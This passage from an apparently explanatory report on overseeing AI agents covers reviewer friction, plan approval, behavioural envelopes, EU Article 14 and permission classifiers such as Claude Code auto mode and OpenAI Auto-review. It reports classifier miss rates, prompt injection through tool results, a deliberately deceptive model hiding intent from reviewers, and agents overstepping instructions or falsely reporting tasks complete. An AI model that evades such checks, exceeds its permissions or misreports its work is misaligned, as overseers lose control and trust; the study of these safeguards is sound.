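Friction helped people resist bad advice, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no advice. Friction didn't improve their results overall, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, presumably because they also rejected some good advice. The three kinds of friction did not differ reliably, so the experiment supports slowing people down in general but gives no special support to making them answer first.

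Users tend to dislike friction, which could discourage companies from using it. Participants found the versions with friction more complex, and people who liked and trusted a version more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. But average preference fell only slightly, from 3.78 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

The drop was clearer among people who enjoy hard thinking, from 3.75 to 3.44, and they also gained the most. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants, it rose from 3% to about 6%, which could again be chance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving friction for the few decisions where it is likely to change the result.

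Choosing an ingredient is very different from reviewing an agent's plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer test, an online experiment with 214 people. In each of five writing tasks, an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it, and three of the plans had a planted fault, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only pressed a button to proceed.

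The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't increase the mental effort people reported. Adding the what-if question didn't help further and may have done harm. Yet users thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their preferences are a poor guide to which kind of friction works.

Friction can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. So the case for friction is reasonable but limited. A well-chosen question seems to help some people on some tasks, but adding more questions won't reliably make people more careful.

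### Approving plans and batches

Another group of measures, decision design, aims to reserve an expert's scarce attention for the decisions that deserve it. In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes together. This is meant to reduce both the fatigue of approving every step and the difficulty of judging a step in isolation. If the refund developer had approved 180 steps one by one, the change to the rounding function and the change to the invoice test might have been a dozen requests apart. In a batch, they would be next to each other, and she could see that one had led to the other.

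Batches come too late for irreversible actions, which need approval at the time. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source system from Microsoft, combines this kind of approval with shared planning. A lead agent writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and nothing runs until she accepts the plan. After that, she can pause the agent at any time or take over its browser.

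The system's "action guard" decides when to ask the user for permission. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask the user.

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the system with simulated users. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, the agent completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with help from a simulated user, a second copy of the same model that had access to a human-written plan for each question. The agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, although it also relied on the simulated user for the final answer in 18%. Occasional help from a well-informed partner can evidently improve an agent's results considerably. But a simulated user doesn't get tired, and this one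 had a good plan, so the result is weak evidence about whether people can oversee an agent. The model was GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, and today's agents would have less to gain from such help.

Twelve people then used the system for an hour. Each ran three jobs at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes from a website and calculating the savings from annual passes to an aquarium. They gave it a usability score of 74.58 out of 100, but only five agreed they would like to use it frequently. Seven edited plans to fit their own preferences, which no agent could have guessed.

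Six of them thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two preferred more approvals than strictly needed. Those who mentioned payments, emails or subscriptions wanted to approve them. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after asking for the change themselves.

This kind of action guard would probably not have helped the refund developer. Editing a test is easy to undo, so a rule based on irreversibility would allow it, and the harm would come later from the invoices. She would have needed a rule about the subject matter, such as requiring the agent to ask before changing the expected result of an existing test. Mitchell and colleagues call such rules bounded autonomy specifications, and writing one requires already knowing what could go wrong.

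### Whether better transparency is enough

Clearer explanations and fuller records may not remove the need for friction. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that people rarely study explanations in detail, and that explanations can be wrong or act as anchors themselves. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) makes transparency one of its three pillars of safe agents and proposes reducing human involvement in stages as an agent proves reliable. This staged approach tracks the agent's reliability but not its reviewers' alertness, which may well fall as reliability rises.

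Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington had found that *Magentic-UI* users missed small but important errors, so they tested three ways of summarising a finished job (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, the second was a short text with links to evidence, and the third was a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the assumptions the agent had made.

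Twelve people used all three summaries to judge the agent's answers. When an answer was wrong, their verdicts were right 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. They did different tasks with each summary, so the comparison is rough. Their comments help to explain why the flowchart did badly. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

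The researchers then built a full interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it on twelve people, who found errors faster than with the original display, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, the study can't rule out a modest gain in accuracy. The extra confidence is still worrying, because people who feel sure have less reason to look again.

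Research suggests that transparency helps when it makes an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out. By this standard, a longer trace doesn't help the refund developer, but a line such as "changed the expected total in one invoice test" would, because she can check it in seconds.

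### Cues about which tasks need care

A display could also tell the user how much care a job needs before it starts. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes to derive such cues from Chatbot Arena, a service where people compare two models' replies to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Gu's method sorts the prompts into 30 types of task by their meaning. It then calculates two numbers:

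$$w_{m,c} = \frac{\text{comparisons of type } c \text{ that model } m \text{ wins}}{\text{comparisons of type } c \text{ that include } m}, \qquad d_c = \frac{\text{ties in type } c}{\text{comparisons of type } c}$$

The system shows the user what type of task her request seems to be, and she can correct this. It then picks the model with the highest win rate $w_{m,c}$ for that type. If the tie rate $d_c$ is above a set threshold, it takes precautions, such as asking a clarifying question or having a second model audit the work. It shows the user the reasons for its choice and keeps a log.

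Gu did not test the cues on users. The evidence is two statistical checks on the Arena data, in which knowing the type of task improved predictions of how people would vote and how difficult a prompt was. Ties are also a doubtful warning sign, since a tie can mean that both replies were excellent. The votes concern single replies, so they are weak evidence of how an agent will do over an hour of work. Win rates record what people liked, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that people prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical. The idea of directing attention to the riskier jobs seems sound, but it needs a better measure of risk.

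### Planted errors and the surveillance of reviewers

In a log, approval from a careful reviewer looks the same as approval from someone who has stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues propose several kinds of behavioural monitoring to distinguish the two. The most direct is to plant known errors in the agent's output and record whether the reviewer catches them. They cite research from airport security, where software projects images of fictional threats into X-ray pictures of luggage. If a reviewer misses a planted error, her employer can give her a break, other work or more training.

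Other signals take less effort to collect but are harder to interpret than planted errors, where the right answer is known. Software could check whether reviewers take longer over complicated changes, or whether they disagree with the agent less often over time. Fewer disagreements might mean that the reviewers have stopped paying attention or that the agent has improved.

A few planted errors still give only a rough estimate of the share of errors one reviewer catches. If she catches seven out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The organisation also has to remove every planted error she misses before the work goes out.

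Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all this is workplace surveillance. An employer could reuse the data to judge people's performance. The measures would also be subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A reviewer who knows that software is timing her can leave the page open for longer. Mitchell and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work. Reporting results only for whole teams would be a partial answer, because it would give managers less to hold against individuals and the larger samples would make the results more reliable.

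### What employers would have to change

The other three groups of measures depend mostly on employers, and a better interface can't replace them.

Training includes regular practice at doing the job without AI. It aims to prevent the loss of skill, especially to the point where nobody in an organisation understands the work well enough to oversee it. At the online shop, for example, each developer could fix a billing bug by hand every month.

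People get tired however motivated they are, and workload measures are meant to reduce that fatigue. One such measure is a rotation policy, under which reviewers switch between tasks, or between working with the agent and working without it. Rotation also gives them some of the hands-on knowledge they don't get from watching the agent.

Role design deals with what a reviewer stands to gain. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval. The refund developer wants to close the bug report, so she has a reason to believe the message that the bug is fixed. She has another reason if her employer counts how many reports she closes.

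These measures use up some of the time that agents save, and Mitchell and colleagues don't estimate how much. They recommend using several measures together to interrupt the feedback loop in different places, but they haven't tested the combination. Their recommendation is sensible if the measures work independently. But Ghosh and colleagues found no benefit from combining two prompts, so the effects may not add up.

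### The refund job with some of the measures in place

Suppose the shop adopts a few of these ideas. Before her meeting, the developer takes two minutes to write that the fix should change the refund code but nothing that invoices use. The shop's agents can edit code freely but must ask before changing the expected result of an existing test.

Forty minutes later, the agent has changed the rounding function and the invoice test has failed. The agent needs permission to update the total, so it stops. The developer returns to a single request that shows both changes and the assumption that invoices may round the same way as refunds. She compares it with her note, sees that the agent has gone outside the refund code, and rejects the change. She also knows the assumption is wrong, because she fixed an invoice bug by hand last month. After the agent tries again, a colleague with no stake in the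 bug report reviews the result.

The assumption on her screen is the least dependable part of this arrangement, because the agent wrote it and could have left it out. Her note and the rule about tests don't depend on the agent's account of its work, but they delay the job. She returns from her meeting to find it unfinished, and if she had been running ten agents, several might have been waiting for her.

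## The case for human judgement before the agent acts

The note that the developer wrote before her meeting and the rule that agents must ask before changing a test did most to protect the online shop's invoices. Both were in place before the agent started. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people who delegate to agents need to exercise much of their judgement before the agent acts, by deciding what it is for, what it may do and when it has to stop and ask. They call this anticipatory oversight.

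### Small actions and large patterns

Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose agent runs her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving each item would more or less mean doing the job herself again, but if she waited for a monthly summary, she would learn too late about meetings she wanted to attend. Few items matter much by themselves, so it isn't obvious when she should step in.

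Over one week the agent declines a series of meetings between a supervisor and her students, each time for a good reason, such as short notice or a slot already taken. Together the refusals leave the students without supervision, which she would never have agreed to. The agent also forwards an unpublished, confidential manuscript to half a dozen people who each have some reason to see it, and soon it is circulating widely.

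A taken slot is a proximal reason, which is close to one action and narrow in scope, while her commitment to her students is a distal reason, which bears on everything the agent does. A self-driving car can brake and merge correctly in response to proximal reasons and still fail to account for the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Someone who reviews actions one at a time mostly sees proximal reasons, and Baum and colleagues conclude that the user has to set out the distal ones before the agent starts. A human secretary would learn them from colleagues and conversation, but an agent doesn't learn on the job in this way.

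This argument is strongest for actions that take effect immediately, like declining a meeting. The developer in the refund job could still review a batch of code changes before any customer saw them, so she did not have to approve every step to avoid finding out about a problem too late.

### What counts as oversight

Baum and colleagues count instructions as oversight only if they set out a "normative agenda", which covers the purposes of the delegation, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand back to a person. The agent must also track the agenda, meaning that it would behave differently if the agenda were different. If the group head's agenda puts students first and the agent goes on declining them, the agenda does not amount to oversight.

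The system that connects the agenda to the agent also has to meet three conditions:

- Articulability: it can hold the agenda as reasons that have exceptions and can outweigh one another, which a flat list of rules cannot express.
- Inspectability: a person can compare the agent's record with the agenda, across many actions as well as one by one, in an amount of time she actually has.
- Modifiability: when she changes one consideration, the change reaches the agent quickly and reliably, without anyone retraining the model.

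The group head has to keep using these abilities. She writes the agenda, lets the agent work, inspects what it did and revises the agenda. In each round, she may discover a commitment she had never thought to write down. She also continues to oversee the agent while it works, because she specifies in the agenda when it must call her in.

Baum and colleagues doubt that today's agents meet the three conditions. They cite a study of live agents under attack that recorded eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task complete when it wasn't. They say that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and can't yet have it, organisations should put off deploying them. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiment testing whether people who write agendas keep better control.

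They also hold that whoever sets the agenda must answer for any harm her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. Answering means explaining and justifying, and she is to blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. She has this duty because she had an earlier chance to take precautions, so that chance has to be real. *Context Engineering* borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish to describe the position of someone who bears responsibility for automated decisions without any real influence over them. An employee who inherits an agenda from head office could easily end up in that position.

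### Specifications and behavioural envelopes

An agent receives its agenda mainly as context, so context engineering is a means of oversight as well as a way to save tokens. *Context Engineering* adds two tasks to choosing what an agent reads. Intent engineering means telling the agent which goals matter most and what it may sacrifice for them. Specification engineering means turning a company's policies, quality standards and unwritten agreements into consistent documents that all its agents can use.

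The payments company Klarna illustrates what can happen without human judgement before an agent acts. Its customer service agent did the work of 853 full-time employees and saved about $60 million, but in May 2025 the chief executive admitted that the company had cut costs too hard and that service had suffered. *Context Engineering* suggests that nobody had told the agent how to weigh savings against customers' loyalty. This is an inference, and other explanations are possible, but it is plausible because a reviewer who checked replies one at a time could have found each of them correct.

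Text in a context window is a weak barrier, since compaction can drop it and the model can misread it. Software can enforce the most important limits, for example through a payment tool that rejects large sums. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, combine such limits in a "behavioural envelope", the full range of behaviour that an application built around agents may carry out. They define it over traces:

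$$\mathcal{E}_S = \{\tau \in \mathcal{T} : \text{Permitted}_S(\tau) = 1\}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ contains every possible trace $\tau$, and $S$ is the specification that people write. The definition covers whole traces because the order of actions can matter. Reading a customer database may be harmless, but reading it and then sending a message to an outsider may leak private data.

The specification lists the tools and data that each agent may use, how much it may decide alone, where a person must approve, whether it may create sub-agents, and how much time and money it may spend. When an agent proposes a step, software can allow it, block it, remove the objectionable part or send it to a person. The agents can't widen these limits themselves, because any change needs separate authorisation.

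Luo and Leon-Garcia ran a prototype 50 times on each of three applications. In half of the runs, they showed every agent tools that it had no permission to use. The agents proposed 187 forbidden actions in those runs, and the software refused them all, which is evidence that software can hold agents to a set of limits. But a script approved every request for human review, so the trial did not test whether people make good decisions about such requests. It also did not test whether people write good limits.

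### An envelope for refunds

Suppose the online shop now wants an agent to answer customers' requests for refunds, about 400 a day. The manager of customer service might write the following:

| Part of the specification | What the manager writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Refund customers who are owed money. Accuracy matters more than speed. |
| Authority | Read orders and delivery records. Pay only to the card used for the purchase. Accept returns within 30 days of dispatch. |
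| Considerations | Treat customers alike. Nobody should lose money through the shop's mistake. |
| Escalation | Ask a person about any refund over €100 and any case the policy does not cover. |
| Stopping conditions | Stop for the day once refunds reach €5,000. |

The software allows a refund when a customer returns a €30 kettle in time, but blocks the payment when another customer wants the money on a different card. If the agent drafts a reply that mentions the shop's private fraud score, the software deletes the score before the message goes out. It sends a €240 refund request to the manager, along with the order history and the agent's reasons.

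At the end of the month she reads the refusals together and notices that many went to customers on remote islands. Parcels take ten days to reach these customers, so they have only 20 days to return anything. Each refusal followed the policy, and none had come to her for approval. She hadn't known that the starting date mattered until she read them together, and she changes the policy to count from delivery.

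An agent could also stay inside this envelope and do the job badly, for instance by refusing every doubtful request. Luo and Leon-Garcia designed the envelope to prevent harmful behaviour, and they leave open how a specification should define success.

### Autonomy that an agent earns

The manager may want to raise the €100 limit once the agent has done well for a while. An international group of AI developers, government institutes and academics endorsed this as part of its approach in the consensus report from a meeting that Singapore convened in May 2026. Human oversight is the last of the group's ten principles for managing agents. People cannot approve every action in a long chain, so under this principle they should make structured decisions at set points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of what the agent is about to do. They can approve single actions, monitor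 a run, review batches or use another AI system to help. Organisations can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, rather than giving it autonomy by default.

Singapore's framework for agents lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. The refund specification covers high-stakes decisions and user-set limits fairly well, but it has no rule for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden doubling of refunds for one product.

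Showing that an agent is reliable takes many checks. If $n$ checks find no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. If the manager checks 300 refunds and finds nothing wrong, the agent could still be making mistakes in 1% of cases, which is four a day. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, she would need to check about 3,000 refunds without finding a mistake. She would still learn little from those checks about €240 refunds, which the agent has never decided alone. The calculation also assumes that she notices every mistake in the refunds she checks.

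### What Article 14 asks

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act will require providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The oversight needed depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

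Baum and colleagues match their conditions to most of these abilities. Inspectability helps overseers understand and monitor the agent, articulability helps them interpret its output, and modifiability, with tripwires and a way to hand control back, helps them override or stop it. They leave out automation bias, which limits set in advance do little to prevent once an agent pauses and asks for a decision. They claim only that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14. They don't say that an agent that fails their conditions would break the law, because that would depend on the case.

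Others see a problem in Article 14 itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse what it does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reads the article as a duty to choose the form of oversight case by case while the agent runs, and finds no existing enforcement software that can make that choice. The article's wording about the period of use also suggests that limits set in advance won't satisfy it by themselves. A provider would probably have to combine them with monitoring and a working stop button.

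Deployers, the organisations that use a system, also have duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, so deployers would probably be responsible for writing the agenda. It is unclear whether writing their own agenda could modify the system so much that they take on a provider's duties.

There is still time to settle these questions. The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI for employment, education and credit assessment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the Act's duties now apply from 2 August 2028. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that decided which customers could pay by instalments might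 be.

### Putting users in control of the context

A company sets the refund agent's limits, but in *Context-maxxing*, Taylor and Krishna (2026) argue that individual users should control the context their AI systems work from. Their working paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, builds on the popularity of OpenClaw, free software for running agents that received more than 100,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks in January 2026.

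In such a setup, the agent's instructions, working memory and background knowledge are plain text files, such as INSTRUCTIONS.md and MEMORY.md, on a computer the user manages. She can read and edit them, track every change and move them to a different model. With a product like ChatGPT, more of this material stays with the vendor, whose settings and terms determine how she can reuse it. Taylor and Krishna also recommend giving the agent access to as few tools as possible, keeping audit logs and requiring human approval for some actions.

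Taylor and Krishna suggest that this could increase people's "cognitive agency", their capacity to think and act with AI in ways that support control, effectiveness and lasting skill. They cite studies in which people remembered less or gave up sooner when they used AI, and others in which people reasoned better when the prompts made them plan and evaluate. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments used ordinary chat products or similar interfaces and didn't compare user-controlled systems with the usual kind. Taylor and Krishna have tried the approach in their own policy work, without a control group, and they present its effect on human agency as a question for research.

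The approach also makes users responsible for security, and they often have to pay for each use of a model. Unless the model runs on their own machine, its provider still receives the context they send. Users can also own a file without knowing what is in it, because an agent can add to MEMORY.md after every job, much as ACE adds to its playbook.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Eight months after the shop sold a batch of lamps, the manufacturer recalls them because they can catch fire. A customer asks for her money back. The agent's specification allows refunds only within 30 days, but it also states that nobody should lose money through the shop's mistake. The agent must decide whether selling a dangerous lamp was the shop's mistake and, if so, whether that outweighs the deadline. The manager wrote both rules with other cases in mind, and some critics conclude that the agent is now making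 the judgement instead of her.

Longer specifications won't remove the problem. The research group's agent may have standing permission to decline interviews, but that default may be wrong when an old collaborator writes to the group head as a journalist. Baum and colleagues think a more detailed rule could not have prevented this, because a new fact can always overturn a sensible default. They ask only that people write down the reasons they can state now and expect to revise them.

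An agent told to pause on unfamiliar cases may not recognise the request about the lamp as one, since it is a late return and the policy covers late returns. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which language models did well on tidy ethical examples but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts from a noisy description.

Making the agent more cautious has a drawback too. Suppose four of the 400 daily requests are unfamiliar, and the agent pauses on 90% of those and on 5% of the rest. The manager would get about 23 requests a day, and fewer than four would need her. After a few months of that, she might well approve the one about the lamp without reading it properly.

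The other reply is to revise the limits after review, as the manager did for the islands. This works well for mistakes that are frequent, minor and easy to fix. It works less well for serious harms, because the first customer whose request the agent refuses may keep using the lamp and be hurt before anyone reviews the case. For rare and serious harms, the manager needs a blunt rule in advance, such as sending every message that mentions fire or injury to a person. Baum and colleagues also suggest testing a draft agenda in simulated runs, which would find some of these cases before a customer does.

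Both replies depend on the agent keeping to its limits as far as it understands them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that language models may evade oversight because the text they learn from contains many examples of people, organisations and AI systems doing so.

Reviewing the record takes regular time and attention, and Baum and colleagues expect the arrangement to fail if employers don't provide them. Agendas and inspection reports could then become paperwork that only gives the appearance of control. The manager's successor will also find the limits harder to revise, because she may never have handled a refund herself.

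## The case for automated checks instead of routine approval

An agent will sometimes propose an action that even a manager's carefully written limits don't clearly allow or forbid, and someone has to decide while the agent waits. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer to hand most of these decisions to a permission classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action in place of a person. The argument is that people approve routine requests without reading them, so a machine should check each action and people should see the exceptions. OpenAI applies this principle in Codex, its coding agent, where low-risk everyday actions go ahead and riskier ones wait for review.

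Claude Code works this way in auto mode, which became the default on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. Newer versions generally start in auto mode on any plan.

### What people do to avoid the prompts

The case for automated checks holds even if a classifier is no better than a careful reviewer. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. Auto mode is meant for people who have stopped reading the requests, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue, or who have turned them off.

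Requiring more approvals can lead to less oversight, because annoyed users find a way to stop the questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permission checks switched off altogether. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules approving some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff.

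### From a proposed action to a decision

Suppose the refund developer tells Claude Code to "clean up my old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the shop's code, and she has copies on her own machine as well as on a server she shares with colleagues. In auto mode, each action the agent proposes goes through a fixed sequence:

1. Fixed rules come first. The shop can have Claude Code always refuse, always ask about or always allow a certain kind of action. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule that would let the agent run arbitrary programs.
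2. The agent can read files and edit most files in the project without a check. Anthropic's reasoning is that developers can review these edits later through version control, which records every change to the code.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. In the March design, a quick first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model looks again and reasons before it decides.
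4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and either tries something safer or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once she approves an action.

The agent lists the branches and then proposes to delete eleven of them from the shared server. The classifier should block this, because deletion may be irreversible and the developer may have meant only the copies on her machine. The agent could delete the local copies instead, or ask her. If she names the shared branches she wants deleted, the classifier can treat that as permission.

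The second pass makes auto mode bearable to use but less strict. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%. Anthropic also tested 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The first pass missed 6.6% of them and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent.

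If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and its mistakes were independent, an agent that made three different dangerous attempts would get at least one through about 43% of the time. This is a good reason to bring in a person after the classifier has blocked a few attempts.

### The checker needs context too

A permission classifier is a language model, so its decisions also depend on its context. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results of tool calls, because a file or web page can contain text planted to hijack a model (prompt injection). When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on the cases of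 overstepping.

Leaving out tool results can hide information the classifier needs. If an agent looks up a computing job and then cancels it by number, the classifier may have no way to tell whose job it was.

Selected facts about the environment can fill some of these gaps. Uploading the shop's code to a private repository is routine, but the same command would leak the code if the repository were public. Claude Code therefore checks where the code is going. When a command could discard unsaved work, it also checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the result. Organisations can add a plain-language description of the services they trust and the systems they consider sensitive. Anthropic says repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks this context.

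Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for Anthropic with synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment, including repository visibility and rules for handling data. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic and a second set Anthropic never had access to.

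The classifier can also lose context. If the developer says "don't push until I've reviewed it", the classifier blocks uploads for as long as it can read that message. Compaction may remove the message, which also removes the restriction. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

Independent evidence suggests that the most useful context is a clear statement of what the agent may do. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, recorded actions that Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code proposed in response to vague requests. They then gave each product's checker the same actions again, with and without a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete:

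| Checker | Forbidden actions allowed, vague request | Forbidden actions allowed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, vague request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The products faced different actions, so the table can't be used to rank them. Claude Code's figures for forbidden actions also come from only 24 cases, but the improvement is large for all three products.

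In a separate test with nine models, adding tool results to a vague request left the miss rate at around 60%. When the request stated the limits, adding tool results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. This makes sense, because knowing that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if the checker also knows that colleagues' files are off limits.

Stating the limits also helped the agents. When they repeated the tasks with the limits in the request, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. But Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were complete, which a busy developer's instructions rarely are. Automated checking still seems to need human judgement in advance, as Baum and colleagues recommend.

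### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version OpenAI released in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and normally blocks access to the internet. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. When Codex needs to do something outside it, a second agent decides whether to allow it.

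OpenAI illustrates this with 10,000 actions from its own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of those and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the rejected actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer usually gets tool results and the messages the agent has shown the user. It can also look up missing facts, although it rarely does. It has more information than Claude Code's classifier, but it is more exposed to planted text and to the agent's account of events. The system interrupts Codex after three rejections in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews.

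The reviewer caught 90.3% of OpenAI's synthetic cases of overstepping. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used only those from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

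Serious harm (severity of at least 7) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which did serious harm, and the systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the manual rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, perhaps because blocked actions look suspicious, the auto mode rate would be 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally harmful. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

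Anthropic also did not assign users to a mode at random. Auto mode was optional at the time, and Anthropic had advised against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure. People who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work under manual approval, and a mistake in that work could more easily reach a severity of 7. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because auto mode sessions can run longer without interruption and so have more chances to go wrong.

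The model's grades add further uncertainty, because Anthropic doesn't say how often they matched a human's. The model also had to judge what a user explicitly asked for, which is close to the judgement that the classifier often gets wrong.

The comparison is still better evidence than a test on invented commands, because it concerns harm in people's real work. Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't choose their mode. Auto mode probably prevents some harm that the average user would let through, but the flagged sessions don't show how much.

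### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Results look much worse when it is unclear what the user has allowed. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on simulated systems in spring 2026, using 128 operations requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch or how risky the job was. Auto mode let through about four in five of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked about one in five permitted actions. The agent completed 33% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 30% without any checks.

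Ji and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, while their stress test put permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make the boundary hard to find. The production comparison instead measured serious harm per session. Deleting a colleague's forgotten file would count as a failure in the stress test but might score very low for severity.

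Missing information explains much of the poor result. Yang and colleagues used the same 128 requests, and 132 of the 143 forbidden actions they recorded broke limits that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. No checker could have reliably inferred those limits. The person who wrote the request might have known them, which is an advantage of asking her. Ji and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, so their study doesn't show how often people would use that knowledge.

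Anthropic has changed auto mode since the spring, and the stress test covered only one model. But when Yang and colleagues later tested newer versions, they found that the checkers still allowed more than half of the forbidden actions when requests were vague.

### Fewer harmful actions and a less informed person

The main objection to automated checks is that they can prevent harm without helping anyone understand what the agent is doing. Neither the production comparison nor the stress test measured what users knew about the agent's work. Someone who answers three questions in 10,000 actions may be safer than someone who answers 720 without reading them, but she has had fewer chances to notice how the work is progressing.

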